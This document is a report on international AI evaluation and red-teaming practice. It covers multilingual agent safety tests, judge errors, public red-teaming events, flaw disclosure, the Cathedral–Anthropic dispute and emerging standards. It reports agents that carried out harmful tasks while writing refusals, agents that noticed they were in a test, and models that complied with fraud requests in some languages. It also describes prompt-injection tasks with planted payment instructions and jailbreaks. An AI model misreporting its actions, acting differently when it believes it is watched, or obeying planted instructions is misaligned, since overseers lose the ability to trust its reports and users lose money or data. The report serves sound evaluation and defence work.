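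The fraud and leaks strand tested two agents. Agent A ran on a large model with secret weights, and Agent B ran on a smaller model with downloadable weights. Each agent attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. These were the languages listed earlier, minus Cantonese and Malay, plus Hindi. The tasks came from seven public benchmarks and a new set by Kenya's institute. Some were originally questions for chatbots, which the testers reworded, for example by changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". The agents' tools, such as one for sending email, were simulated. There were three kinds of task, each with its own definition of a pass.

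| Situation | Tasks per language | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport | 93 | The agent refuses outright |
| The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent reads contains a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger | 38 | The agent ignores or refuses the planted instruction, without refusing the user's own request |
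| The user asks for something harmless that is risky if done carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contains a password | 25 | The agent does the task safely or asks for clarification |

The planted instructions come closest to red teaming because they are real attack techniques. But the testers set them in advance, and no attacker revised them after seeing an agent resist.

The tasks were fairly easy to translate, but the tools were harder because they are computer code. The institutes decided to follow the usual practice of programmers in each country. For Farsi and Telugu, Canada's team kept function names in English and translated only the input and output text. Singapore's team adapted the Kenyan tasks for Hindi by replacing the payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money.

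The names in a task had to match the names in its tools. In one Hindi task, one agent translated people's names into English before looking them up, found nothing and failed. The other kept the Hindi names and succeeded. In Mandarin, agents sometimes planned in Chinese but passed English values to a tool, so they finished only part of the task. Such failures lower a language's score but are not evidence of how willing the agent is to do harm.

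Agent A passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. Agent B passed 14% to 35% and averaged 23%. Agent A did best in English, and its score in Telugu was about 25 points lower. But Agent B did better in French (35%) than in English (24%). In one task, the user asked for a message that would trick customers into changing their mobile-money PIN through a fake link. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu.

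Small differences between these figures mean little. Each agent attempted each task once per language, so a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks. Seah and colleagues also give Agent A's English score as 57% in some places and about 60% in others, perhaps because some teams left out tasks they could not score.

### Judges whose errors cancel out

Two models judged the agents' work, and this time the institutes did not show the models' verdicts to the human annotators. Judge C disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and Judge D on 23% to 41%, depending on the language. The averages were about 23% and 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the annotators.

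Some judges gave verdicts that contradicted their own reasoning. In one case, a judge noted that the agent had started a harmful task but still classified the result as an outright refusal. In other cases, the agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had already done part of the harm, while some judges counted it as a pass because it had not finished.

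The Japanese institute's results for Agent A in English show how an overall score can hide a model judge's errors. On the 93 tasks with harmful requests, people passed 49% of the agent's runs and the judge passed 66%. On the 38 tasks with planted instructions, people passed 66% and the judge only 26%. On the remaining 25 tasks, both passed 68%. The totals are identical, at 88 passes out of 156, or 56%. Someone who compared only these totals would miss that the judge was far too lenient on harmful requests and far too strict on planted instructions.

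The judges' instructions were one likely source of error. Each judge had to identify which of the three situations it was looking at, although the testers already knew, and a judge that got this wrong would then apply the wrong rule. In one task, the user told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. France's institute wrote instructions that removed this classification step and added a question about failed tool calls, and tried them in a full run with another model.

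### Failures that the pass rate hid

An agent can pass a safety test because it is incompetent. Agent B scored about 8 points higher on leak tests in Farsi than in English, mostly on tasks with planted instructions. The Canadian annotators saw many more failed tool calls in Farsi and concluded that the agent was worse at following an attacker's instructions in that language, rather than more careful. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. In other tasks, an agent copied a planted instruction from a web page as ordinary text without recognising it as an instruction, and this also counted as a pass.

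An agent can also appear unsafe because it is incompetent. The agent failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless English tasks, often because it could not use the tools properly. Such failures could lower its safety score in the same way as leaking a password.

Korea's institute found agents whose words did not match their actions. Some warned the user that a task was harmful and then did it. Others carried out the harmful task with a tool and then wrote a refusal. A tester who read only the final message would count the second group as safe, so the annotators had to read the full record of each agent's actions.

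A few agents noticed that they were in a simulation. In English, this happened at least two times with Agent A and five with Agent B. One agent invented an identity, used it to apply for a US Social Security number, and advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It is hard to know whether the agent would have done this for a real application. Singapore's annotators also thought attackers could exploit this by telling an agent that it is in a simulation to get it to comply.

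Canada's institute tested a possible remedy by running the Telugu prompts through Granite Guardian, a small model that flags harmful requests. The model flagged 99% of the fraud prompts and 96.5% of the prompts about private information, including some that the agents had obeyed. These figures do not show how many harmless requests the filter would block.

### What two laboratories have to agree on

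The cybersecurity strand tested how much a test's settings affect its result. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse them. Two agents, Model E and Model F, attempted "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player solves a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. Forty hard exercises came from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. The agents were the attackers, so the exercises tested their skill and were not red teaming of the agents.

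The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of runs, Model E solved about 68% of the Intercode attempts and 10% of the Cybench attempts. Two laboratories using different benchmarks may therefore report very different scores for the same model's "hacking ability". Even if they use the same benchmark, they need to agree on at least five other things.

The first is the prompt. In the 2024 pilot, different prompts accounted for most of a nine-point gap. In the cybersecurity tests, neither of the two more elaborate prompts improved performance. One lowered Model F's Intercode score from 57% to 51%, though the statistical analysis found that prompts had no significant effect overall. Testers cannot assume that a more detailed prompt will improve every model's performance.

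The laboratories also need to provide the same tools. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, both agents ran them through the command line instead. Their success rates fell only slightly, but on Intercode the amount of text they used reportedly rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. If the laboratories had also set a tight limit on text, the missing tool could have changed the scores much more.

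The number of attempts matters because agents are inconsistent. Of the 79 Intercode exercises, Model F solved 45 on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. As with attack success rates, a laboratory that counts an exercise as solved after a single success will report a much higher score than one that averages over all attempts. Five attempts gave nearly as precise an average as ten.

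Sampling settings control how a model chooses among possible next words. The best known is temperature, and raising it makes unlikely words more common. Model E got worse at high temperatures, while Model F changed little, probably because Model F had two further settings that excluded the least likely words at any temperature. So two laboratories can both report "temperature 1" and still run the model under different conditions if their other settings differ. The analysis by Seah and colleagues shows Model E declining, but their list of key findings names Model F instead, and UK AISI repeats the mistake in its summary.

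When an answer is not simply right or wrong, the laboratories need to use the same judge with the same instructions. People who speak the language also have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each kind of task.

Agreement on all five points does not help if the test itself is broken. One Intercode exercise gave the wrong name for a file the agent had to open, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, neither agent could download a file it needed, and both failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The faults did not necessarily cause all those failures, since a better agent could often have worked around them, but a plain score counts every failure against the model.

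The testers also checked whether the agents failed because they reached their limit on tokens, or pieces of text. Model E used up its 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Doubling the limit made almost no difference, because the agent kept repeating plans that had already failed.

### The 2026 best-practice document

At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the Network, whose new name is abbreviated NAAIMES, completed its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance is voluntary and is intended for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

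Several recommendations address problems from the joint exercises. Evaluators who compare models should always score the answers with the same criteria and the same judge. They should also keep the prompt fixed if they want to find out which model does better with it. But to find out what each model can do, they may need to adapt the prompt to the model, as the American team did in the pilot.

An evaluator who keeps changing a prompt until the score rises may end up with one that works only on the questions used to tune it. The Network therefore recommends dividing a benchmark into three separate parts. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for initial trials, 70% to 80% for refining prompts, and the 20% to 30% that evaluators have not seen for calculating the final score.

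The Network also recommends running several trials per question, reporting margins of error, and comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. Evaluators should keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, and record the model version, hosting company and all settings. They should start with small runs to catch faults, and read transcripts of failed attempts. With such records, a second laboratory could trace a discrepancy, as the three institutes did in 2024.

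The guidance leaves out red teaming and tests of agents, so it applies better to the pilot than to the two later exercises, which produced most of the evidence about attacks, tools and misleading scores. It also does not cover how to interpret results or build new tests. NAAIMES lists questions its members have not settled, including what evaluators with little money should do first and how to measure a model's awareness of being tested when its output does not mention the test.

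UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises separate posts by members on other open questions. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole product and not only the model inside it. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but should withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful jailbreaks to prevent misuse and keep the tests out of training data. The Network plans to work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

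## Public red-teaming events and reports from outside researchers

Public red-teaming events invite people from outside the developers to invent new attacks, whereas the government institutes mostly replayed attacks written beforehand. Majumdar and colleagues call a 2023 event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. In late 2024 the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran three more events, each with a government partner. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe all three in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* and recommend the format to other countries. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence and one works for its Singaporean partner, so they are partly assessing their own events.

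### Three exercises in late 2024

In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence held an online contest as part of the pilot of ARIA, a programme run by the American standards agency NIST to assess the risks and impacts of AI. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers sought out lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers. Contestants attacked three language models, trying to cause as many violations as possible. They had to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors or plan nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers.

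These failures are easy to judge because they are mild. Almost anyone can recognise a spoiler, but only a specialist can tell whether instructions for a nerve agent would work. However, getting a model to reveal spoilers is weak evidence about how it handles dangerous requests.

Humane Intelligence picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise on 24–26 October, alongside CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. Kennedy and colleagues do not name the event's US government partner, but NIST clearly influenced the event, since the testers came from its pilot and the rules came from its catalogue of generative AI risks. Two teams attacked office software, including tools that generate video or answer questions about documents, from four companies that had applied to take part. The testers tried to cause failures in six risk categories, then assessed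 how useful the catalogue had been as a guide for red teams.

In Singapore, the partner was the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body. Participants, both online and in person, looked for cultural bias in language models across nine countries and nine languages of the Asia-Pacific region. The results provided data for new benchmarks and pointed to problems that Singapore's government is now working on.

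Kennedy and colleagues conclude that such events produce meaningful results, but their short paper offers little evidence for this. They do not report how many failures any of the three events found, who judged the answers, or whether any failures were fixed. At CAMLIS, the companies had volunteered their products, so the findings at least had an obvious recipient. However, companies that volunteer may be more careful than those that do not.

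### What a crowd adds and what it misses

Kennedy and colleagues argue that in-house red teams often know too much about the system they are testing, rely on the developer's list of harms, and have members with similar backgrounds. According to Majumdar and colleagues, most testing is in English, and most employees who do it have little training in languages, history, culture or law. A translated list of American stereotypes will miss prejudices that only local people recognise, such as those about a surname or a regional accent.

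Having more testers also raises the chance that someone finds a given attack. Suppose that one person in 100 would think of a particular attack. If people think independently, a group of 30 has a 26% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 457 has a 99% chance. In practice, adding people helps less than this, because people who hear about the same contest through the same channels tend to have similar ideas. A few experts may also find attacks that no number of beginners would.

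Small companies stand to gain the most because many build products on another developer's model and, as Kennedy and colleagues observe, may simply trust that it is safe.

Events are much worse at measuring whether a system has improved. An organiser cannot rerun the same contest after a fix, because returning participants know more and new ones have different skills. Turning the successful attacks into a benchmark, as Singapore is doing, makes them repeatable, but a developer can then train its model to resist exactly those attacks.

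Coverage is also uneven. Contestants seeking a high score have good reason to repeat whatever works, so organisers may collect hundreds of versions of one easy attack and nothing on a rarer, more serious failure. Majumdar and colleagues warn against treating red teaming as a hunt for clever "gotcha" moments. They would rather have lawyers, managers and engineers ask together how a product could fail, starting at the planning stage, which is long before a weekend contest on the finished product.

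Testers go home after a red-teaming event, so an engineer who cannot reproduce a failure may have nobody to ask. Organisers also have a responsibility to the testers, because spending hours getting a model to produce abusive or violent material can harm them. Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting this exposure and offering recovery services afterwards.

### After someone finds a flaw

In coordinated disclosure, after someone privately reports an ordinary software bug, the software's maker reproduces it, writes a fix and alerts others who use the same code before anyone publishes the details. The bug usually gets a number in a public catalogue so that everyone knows which bug a warning refers to. Each of these steps is harder when the flaw is in an AI model.

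The developer first has to reproduce a reported jailbreak, which is harder than reproducing a typical software bug. Language models choose their words partly at random, so repeating the same steps may not produce the same answer. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, the developer needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The developer also has to match the finder's setup, including the system message, which ordinary chatbot users often cannot see or report. Even if the developer reproduces the answer, the developer and the finder may disagree about whether it breaks a rule.

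Next, someone has to accept responsibility, which is hard even with ordinary code. The security firm Alt Security recently found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that connects AI assistants to other computer systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, writes that the researchers bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services but did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Other companies therefore have to make many of the repairs, even though the headline names Anthropic.

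The five flaws that Alt Security has publicly identified have fixes, but many of the flaws it reported privately do not yet. Researchers often wait for a fix before they publish, so this difference does not show that publicity speeds up repairs.

It can be harder to tell who should fix a flaw in an AI system than in an ordinary program with a maintainer. If a bank's chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice, the cause may be the model, the bank's instructions, a document the model read, or some combination of these. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers can read a program's source code to find a mistake, but often cannot explain why a model failed.

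Fixing a reported flaw is the hardest step. A developer can quickly block the exact wording of a jailbreak, but an attacker can reword it. Retraining the model to refuse more broadly may stop the new wording too, but may also make the model refuse more harmless requests. If the model's weights are public, the developer cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

Sinha and colleagues draw on the few flaws in conventional computing that nobody can fully fix. Examples include Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, and the insecure protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks, which is too widely used to replace. Engineers respond to these flaws by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder to carry out, and adding further layers of defence. For AI models, they suggest treating an unfixable weakness as a class and recording each working attack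 as a separate flaw within it. A developer could then truthfully report that it had blocked one attack without implying that it had removed the weakness.

Other developers whose models have the same flaw then need a warning. In June 2026, Amazon raised concerns about a jailbreak it had found in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with those concerns, that the jailbreak got the model to write "proofs of concept", programs that demonstrate a software flaw. Security teams use these to understand and repair flaws, though attackers can use them too. Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, described the prompts as designed for defensive work. Alex Stamos, a security executive who had spoken with the technical staff involved, said the findings did not appear unique to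 Anthropic's models.

That month, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply, and objected that the security concern did not justify the order. More than 100 security experts and executives protested that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws but not uniquely so. If they and Stamos were right, the order removed one company's models while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. A routine procedure for testing a reported jailbreak on several developers' models could have settled the question before anyone acted.

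The final step is publication. In ordinary software, the person who finds a flaw delays publishing it because a fix is coming. This arrangement fails when no fix is in sight, because continued silence leaves customers unaware of the risk and full publication gives attackers a working method. A compromise, in line with the Canadian institute's advice on jailbreaks, is to publish everything except the wording of the prompts. This warns customers, but other researchers then have to ask for the prompts to check the result.

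### Legal protection for testers

A researcher who tries to make a chatbot produce forbidden content may be breaking its terms of service, and the company could close the researcher's account or even sue. In 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposed that developers promise not to take either step against people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Kennedy and colleagues cite it among the calls for more outside testing.

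In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal anti-hacking law over good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It also covers research on security flaws, so it may not protect someone who shows that a chatbot gives racist advice. President Trump's 2026 executive order on AI set up a voluntary framework in which the federal government can vet advanced models for up to a month before release. The framework gives access to government testers but not to independent ones.

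Many outside testers rely on bug bounties, in which a company sets the rules and pays for reports of flaws. Microsoft paid over $20 million to 562 researchers in 64 countries in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. That was up from $17 million to 344 researchers a year earlier, partly because Microsoft began to accept reports on open-source and third-party code. Bounties are better suited to flaws that a company can confirm and fix than to a bias that shows up only across hundreds of conversations.

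### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into some of Anthropic's internal business systems. The agents got in through flaws in software that Anthropic buys from other companies. In a draft report, Cathedral listed meeting records, salary details and staff chats about advanced models among the data it had reached. Cathedral says it worked within Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. The case involves office software rather than a model's behaviour, but it raises the question of how far a bounty programme's permission extends.

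Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, model weights or the code of its AI systems. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the bounty rules, failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed best practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, and called the findings a wake-up call for American companies.

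The two companies also differ on how long the break-in took. Cathedral says in its draft that its agents found a way in within 12 hours. Anthropic says the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its own software. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* concludes that the 12 hours cover only the successful phase. Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

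Both companies had reasons to present the episode as they did. Cathedral sells security tools to the US government and had recently won contracts with three federal agencies, while Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Stamos, who was more independent and read the report at the Post's invitation, thought the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His view supports Cathedral on the importance of the finding but does not settle whether Cathedral obeyed the rules.

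The dispute exposes a gap in safe harbours. Anthropic can promise not to sue people who test its own systems, but it cannot give them permission to attack a supplier's systems. Attackers do not respect that boundary, so a test that stops there will miss real ways in. A bounty programme could address this by listing the suppliers that have agreed to testing and telling researchers to stop and report as soon as they reach real data. It could also require a complete log of what the researchers did, so that a neutral reviewer could check whether Cathedral had disclosed everything.

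### Microsoft's alliance and the charge of theatre

A company can avoid many of these disputes by choosing which outside researchers it works with. In July 2026 Microsoft launched the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes the program's two parts. Microsoft funded research on AI safety and security at 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on what they study or conclude. It is also building a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and kinds of attack, who will join its red team for tests that need their knowledge.

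The alliance could fill the gaps in language and local knowledge that public events address, and follow-up is easier because the specialists work directly with staff who can pass findings on to engineers. But Microsoft decides which specialists to invite and what they test, and it does not commit in the announcement to publishing what they find. By contrast, Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest returns* (2025), about its public hacking event, encourages researchers to share their discoveries responsibly.

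The gifts look small. Pistorius (2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 gifts were that size, they would total $450,000, about 2% of what Microsoft paid in bug bounties that year. A laboratory that receives a gift without conditions is free to criticise the donor, but it may hesitate if it hopes for another.

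Critics have long suspected that some red teaming is mainly for show. In 2024, Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha and colleagues asked in the title of a paper whether it was a "silver bullet or security theater". Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "performative" unless the organisation records the problems found, ranks them by risk, acts on them, and checks that the fixes have not caused new ones. They do not expect the organisation to fix every problem, since it may reasonably accept a minor risk.

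By this test, the three public exercises of 2024 remain unproven. Singapore used its results in new benchmarks, but Kennedy and colleagues do not trace any finding from the events to a repaired product. EXTRA is too new to judge. Microsoft presented it alongside new security products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*, so it clearly has some promotional value, but its testing may still be useful.

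The Cathedral intrusion had the clearest practical result, although the company's behaviour was disputed. Anthropic closed the route into its systems and stopped using the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it. The flaws were in conventional software and had identifiable owners. Organisers of public events on AI models could make their results easier to assess by publishing how many distinct failures they found, who judged them, and how many could still be reproduced six months later.

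## Written standards and government rules for red teaming

Without a common procedure, two red teams can report very different figures for the same system. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to answer any given forbidden request 2% of the time. A team that tries it once on each request will report an attack success rate of about 2%. A team that tries it 50 times on each request, and counts the attack as successful if any try works, will report about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the percentages would probably think they described different models.

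Nobody can convert a success rate per attempt into a success rate after 50 tries, or the reverse, without more information. A rate of 2% per attempt implies 64% after 50 tries if the attempts are independent and the model is equally weak on every request. If the jailbreak instead always works on 2% of requests and never on the rest, the rate stays at 2% however many times a team tries. An average of 2% per attempt is therefore compatible with anything from 2% to 64% after 50 tries, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do even better.

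Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* names three choices behind any such figure: the number of attempts, the set of prompts and the judge. It cites a 2025 position paper by Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that these choices often explain the reported differences between attack methods, rather than the quality of the attacks. A standard that made results comparable would have to fix at least the following:

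- The rule that the team is testing. Some prompt sets include ambiguous questions that a model might reasonably answer, so one team may record a failure where another sees good service.
- The attacker's access and budget. Someone who has a model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely, while someone who uses the public API sees only the replies. Working time, money and computing power also matter.
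- The number of attempts per target, and whether the team stops at the first success.
- The judge, including its instructions and how often it disagrees with people.
- The reporting format, including the model version and which safeguards were on.

These choices also affect each other. Suppose a model never breaks the rule, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless answers. With one attempt per target, the team will report a 1% attack success rate. With 50 attempts, it will report about 40% if the judge's errors are independent. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) examines unstable judges in automated red-teaming tools, which write the attacks, score the answers and report a single attack success rate. It proposes a way to measure how unreliable such scores are.

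### What the existing texts settle

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, wrote its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (20 October 2026) for working testers. The manual divides an exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the places an attacker could target, exploitation, persistence (keeping access once inside), impact assessment, reporting, and remediation. It covers models, the applications around them, and agents.

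According to the security company NeuralTrust, the manual's metrics include attack success rate, false-positive rate and pass@k. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the opening example, pass@1 is 2% and pass@50 is 64%. Reporting both figures removes much of the confusion. NeuralTrust also describes how teams turn successful attacks into tests that they rerun whenever the software changes.

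Two teams that follow the same phases may still produce scores that are not comparable, because they can choose different budgets and judges. The step-by-step guide from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's institute, has the same limitation. However, its separate step for keeping records during the attacks would help a second team find out why its results differ from the first team's.

Formal international standards are at an earlier stage. ISO and IEC, which publish standards for most industries, are writing a series on testing AI. ISO/IEC (2025) published Part 2, an overview that applies existing software-testing standards to AI, in November 2025. According to ISO/IEC, Part 7 is planned to cover red teaming, including terminology, the choice of risks and attack routes, and methods for planning and carrying out an assessment. The project reached stage 20.00 on 15 April 2025, on a scale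 where 60.60 means published. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, gives the same starting date and lists the text as an approved work item, which is an early drafting stage.

Part 8 covers systems that turn text prompts into text. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reports that Singapore proposed it, with a focus on benchmarks and red teaming. A working group has prepared a draft, according to ISO/IEC, but Part 8 builds on Part 7, so delays to Part 7 may hold it up. The organisers of a meeting of the responsible committee expected more than 35 national bodies to attend, including those of the United States and China. Such a wide membership tends to slow drafting, but it also extends ISO/IEC's reach to China, which does not belong to the network of government institutes.

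NIST has mostly worked on definitions and measurement. In recent documents it calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and its AI center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft of 9 November, classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Two red teams could use these terms to state exactly what access each had. The draft focuses on agents, and NIST is accepting comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

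Another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February. Uplift is the extra ability that a model gives someone, for example to carry out a cyberattack. Researchers usually measure it by comparing people who have the model's help with people who do not. Uplift matters for red teaming because a jailbreak that produces forbidden but useless text is much less serious than one that helps an attacker succeed. NIST has also published evaluation guidance, AI 800-2. According to UK AISI, the institutes' best-practice document builds on this guidance, but that document leaves out red teaming.

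*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents misbehave during training or testing. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that get around its operator's limits, without instructions from the operator or an attacker. If an agent leaves its test environment because a red-teamer told it to, that is a red-team finding but not a control incident. Developers who define incidents differently will report different numbers of them from the same events.

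### The duty in European law

Unlike all these texts, the EU AI Act binds developers by law. Its testing duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any such model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to conduct and document adversarial testing, which in practice means red teaming. The duty took effect in August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could fine developers for breaches from August 2026.

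The EU's AI Act required standardised protocols when ISO and IEC had barely started on theirs. A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills part of the gap. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to test models hard enough to match what a determined misuser could achieve, and to bring in independent outside evaluators. They can skip the outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none.

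The code goes furthest on reporting. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that includes the test results and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so officials can judge some of the answers themselves. But developers decide how many attempts to make and which judge to use. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is needed to deal with the risks, so the AI Office can compare two developers much better than their customers can.

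A separate European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, covers the security of AI systems. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* explains that developers must test a system's security before release, and that organisations operating the system are expected to test it again before deploying it. The standard also encourages the use of independent testers. HackerOne sells access to such testers, so it would benefit from a broad reading of that provision.

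### America's classified tests

The United States has written a procedure for testing the most advanced models but has not published it. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that developers may then give the government early access to a sufficiently capable model for up to 30 days. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports.

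On 3 August the White House said that its voluntary framework for testing AI models was finished. It did not release the document, disclose the testing metrics or say when companies would begin using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

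*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes tests that measure how well a model can attack other systems. They test the model's skill and do not red team its own safeguards. But their results depend on many of the same choices as red-teaming results, including the number of attempts.

Developers have a strong incentive to join voluntary testing when the government is watching who does. In June, before the framework was complete, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for government review. Hale (2026) reports in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that the White House publicly urged Meta to do the same.

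There are good reasons to keep parts of such a test secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to solve them, or to fail them so that it isn't classed as dangerous. Hacking tasks may contain unpatched flaws in real software. Foreign intelligence services could learn from a published threshold what the NSA considers a serious threat. Developers may also be more willing to hand over unreleased models if the results stay private. Britain's institute made a similar choice in its first months. techUK (2024) reported that the institute would not disclose its methods or detailed results, to prevent manipulation.

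These arguments are much stronger for the tasks than for the procedure. A developer gains little unfair advantage from knowing that its model will get a command line, a fixed limit on text and 50 attempts at each task. Canada's institute roughly agrees, arguing for openness about methods but not about dangerous datasets.

Keeping the procedure secret makes the results much less useful to others. If the government announced that two models had passed, outsiders could not tell whether testers had made the same number of attempts on both or whether the passing threshold had changed between the tests. Another country's institute could not repeat the work, so a developer might have to go through a separate test in every country. Mistakes would also be harder to find, since the three institutes in the 2024 pilot could explain the differences between their scores only by exchanging code and logs.

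In civilian testing, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will grade models on exclusive data in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If a single body holds the data and tests every developer's models under the same published conditions, customers can compare the scores even though nobody can train on the questions. Customers still have to trust that body to write good questions and score the answers correctly.

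### Britain's plan and the Paris Call

Britain wants to agree on practice first and write formal standards later. Its prime minister told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that it would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, explains the institute's part in this. The institute plans to work with developers and others, including CAISSI, on the practices it considers most urgent, and these could later inform formal technical standards. It argues that risk management practices have fallen behind the models, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development.

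The institute is not seeking to make any of this mandatory, and it could not do so alone. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but warn that its access has been under threat. This dependence may affect the standards too, because an institute that needs a developer's permission to test its next model has a reason to avoid rules the developer would dislike. But developers are also more likely to follow practices they helped to write.

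The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) sets out a declaration that governments and companies signed on 9 November at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with shared technical standards and tools. They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository that could include red-teaming protocols and stress-test results. If they do this, outsiders could for the first time compare results from several governments and rival companies.

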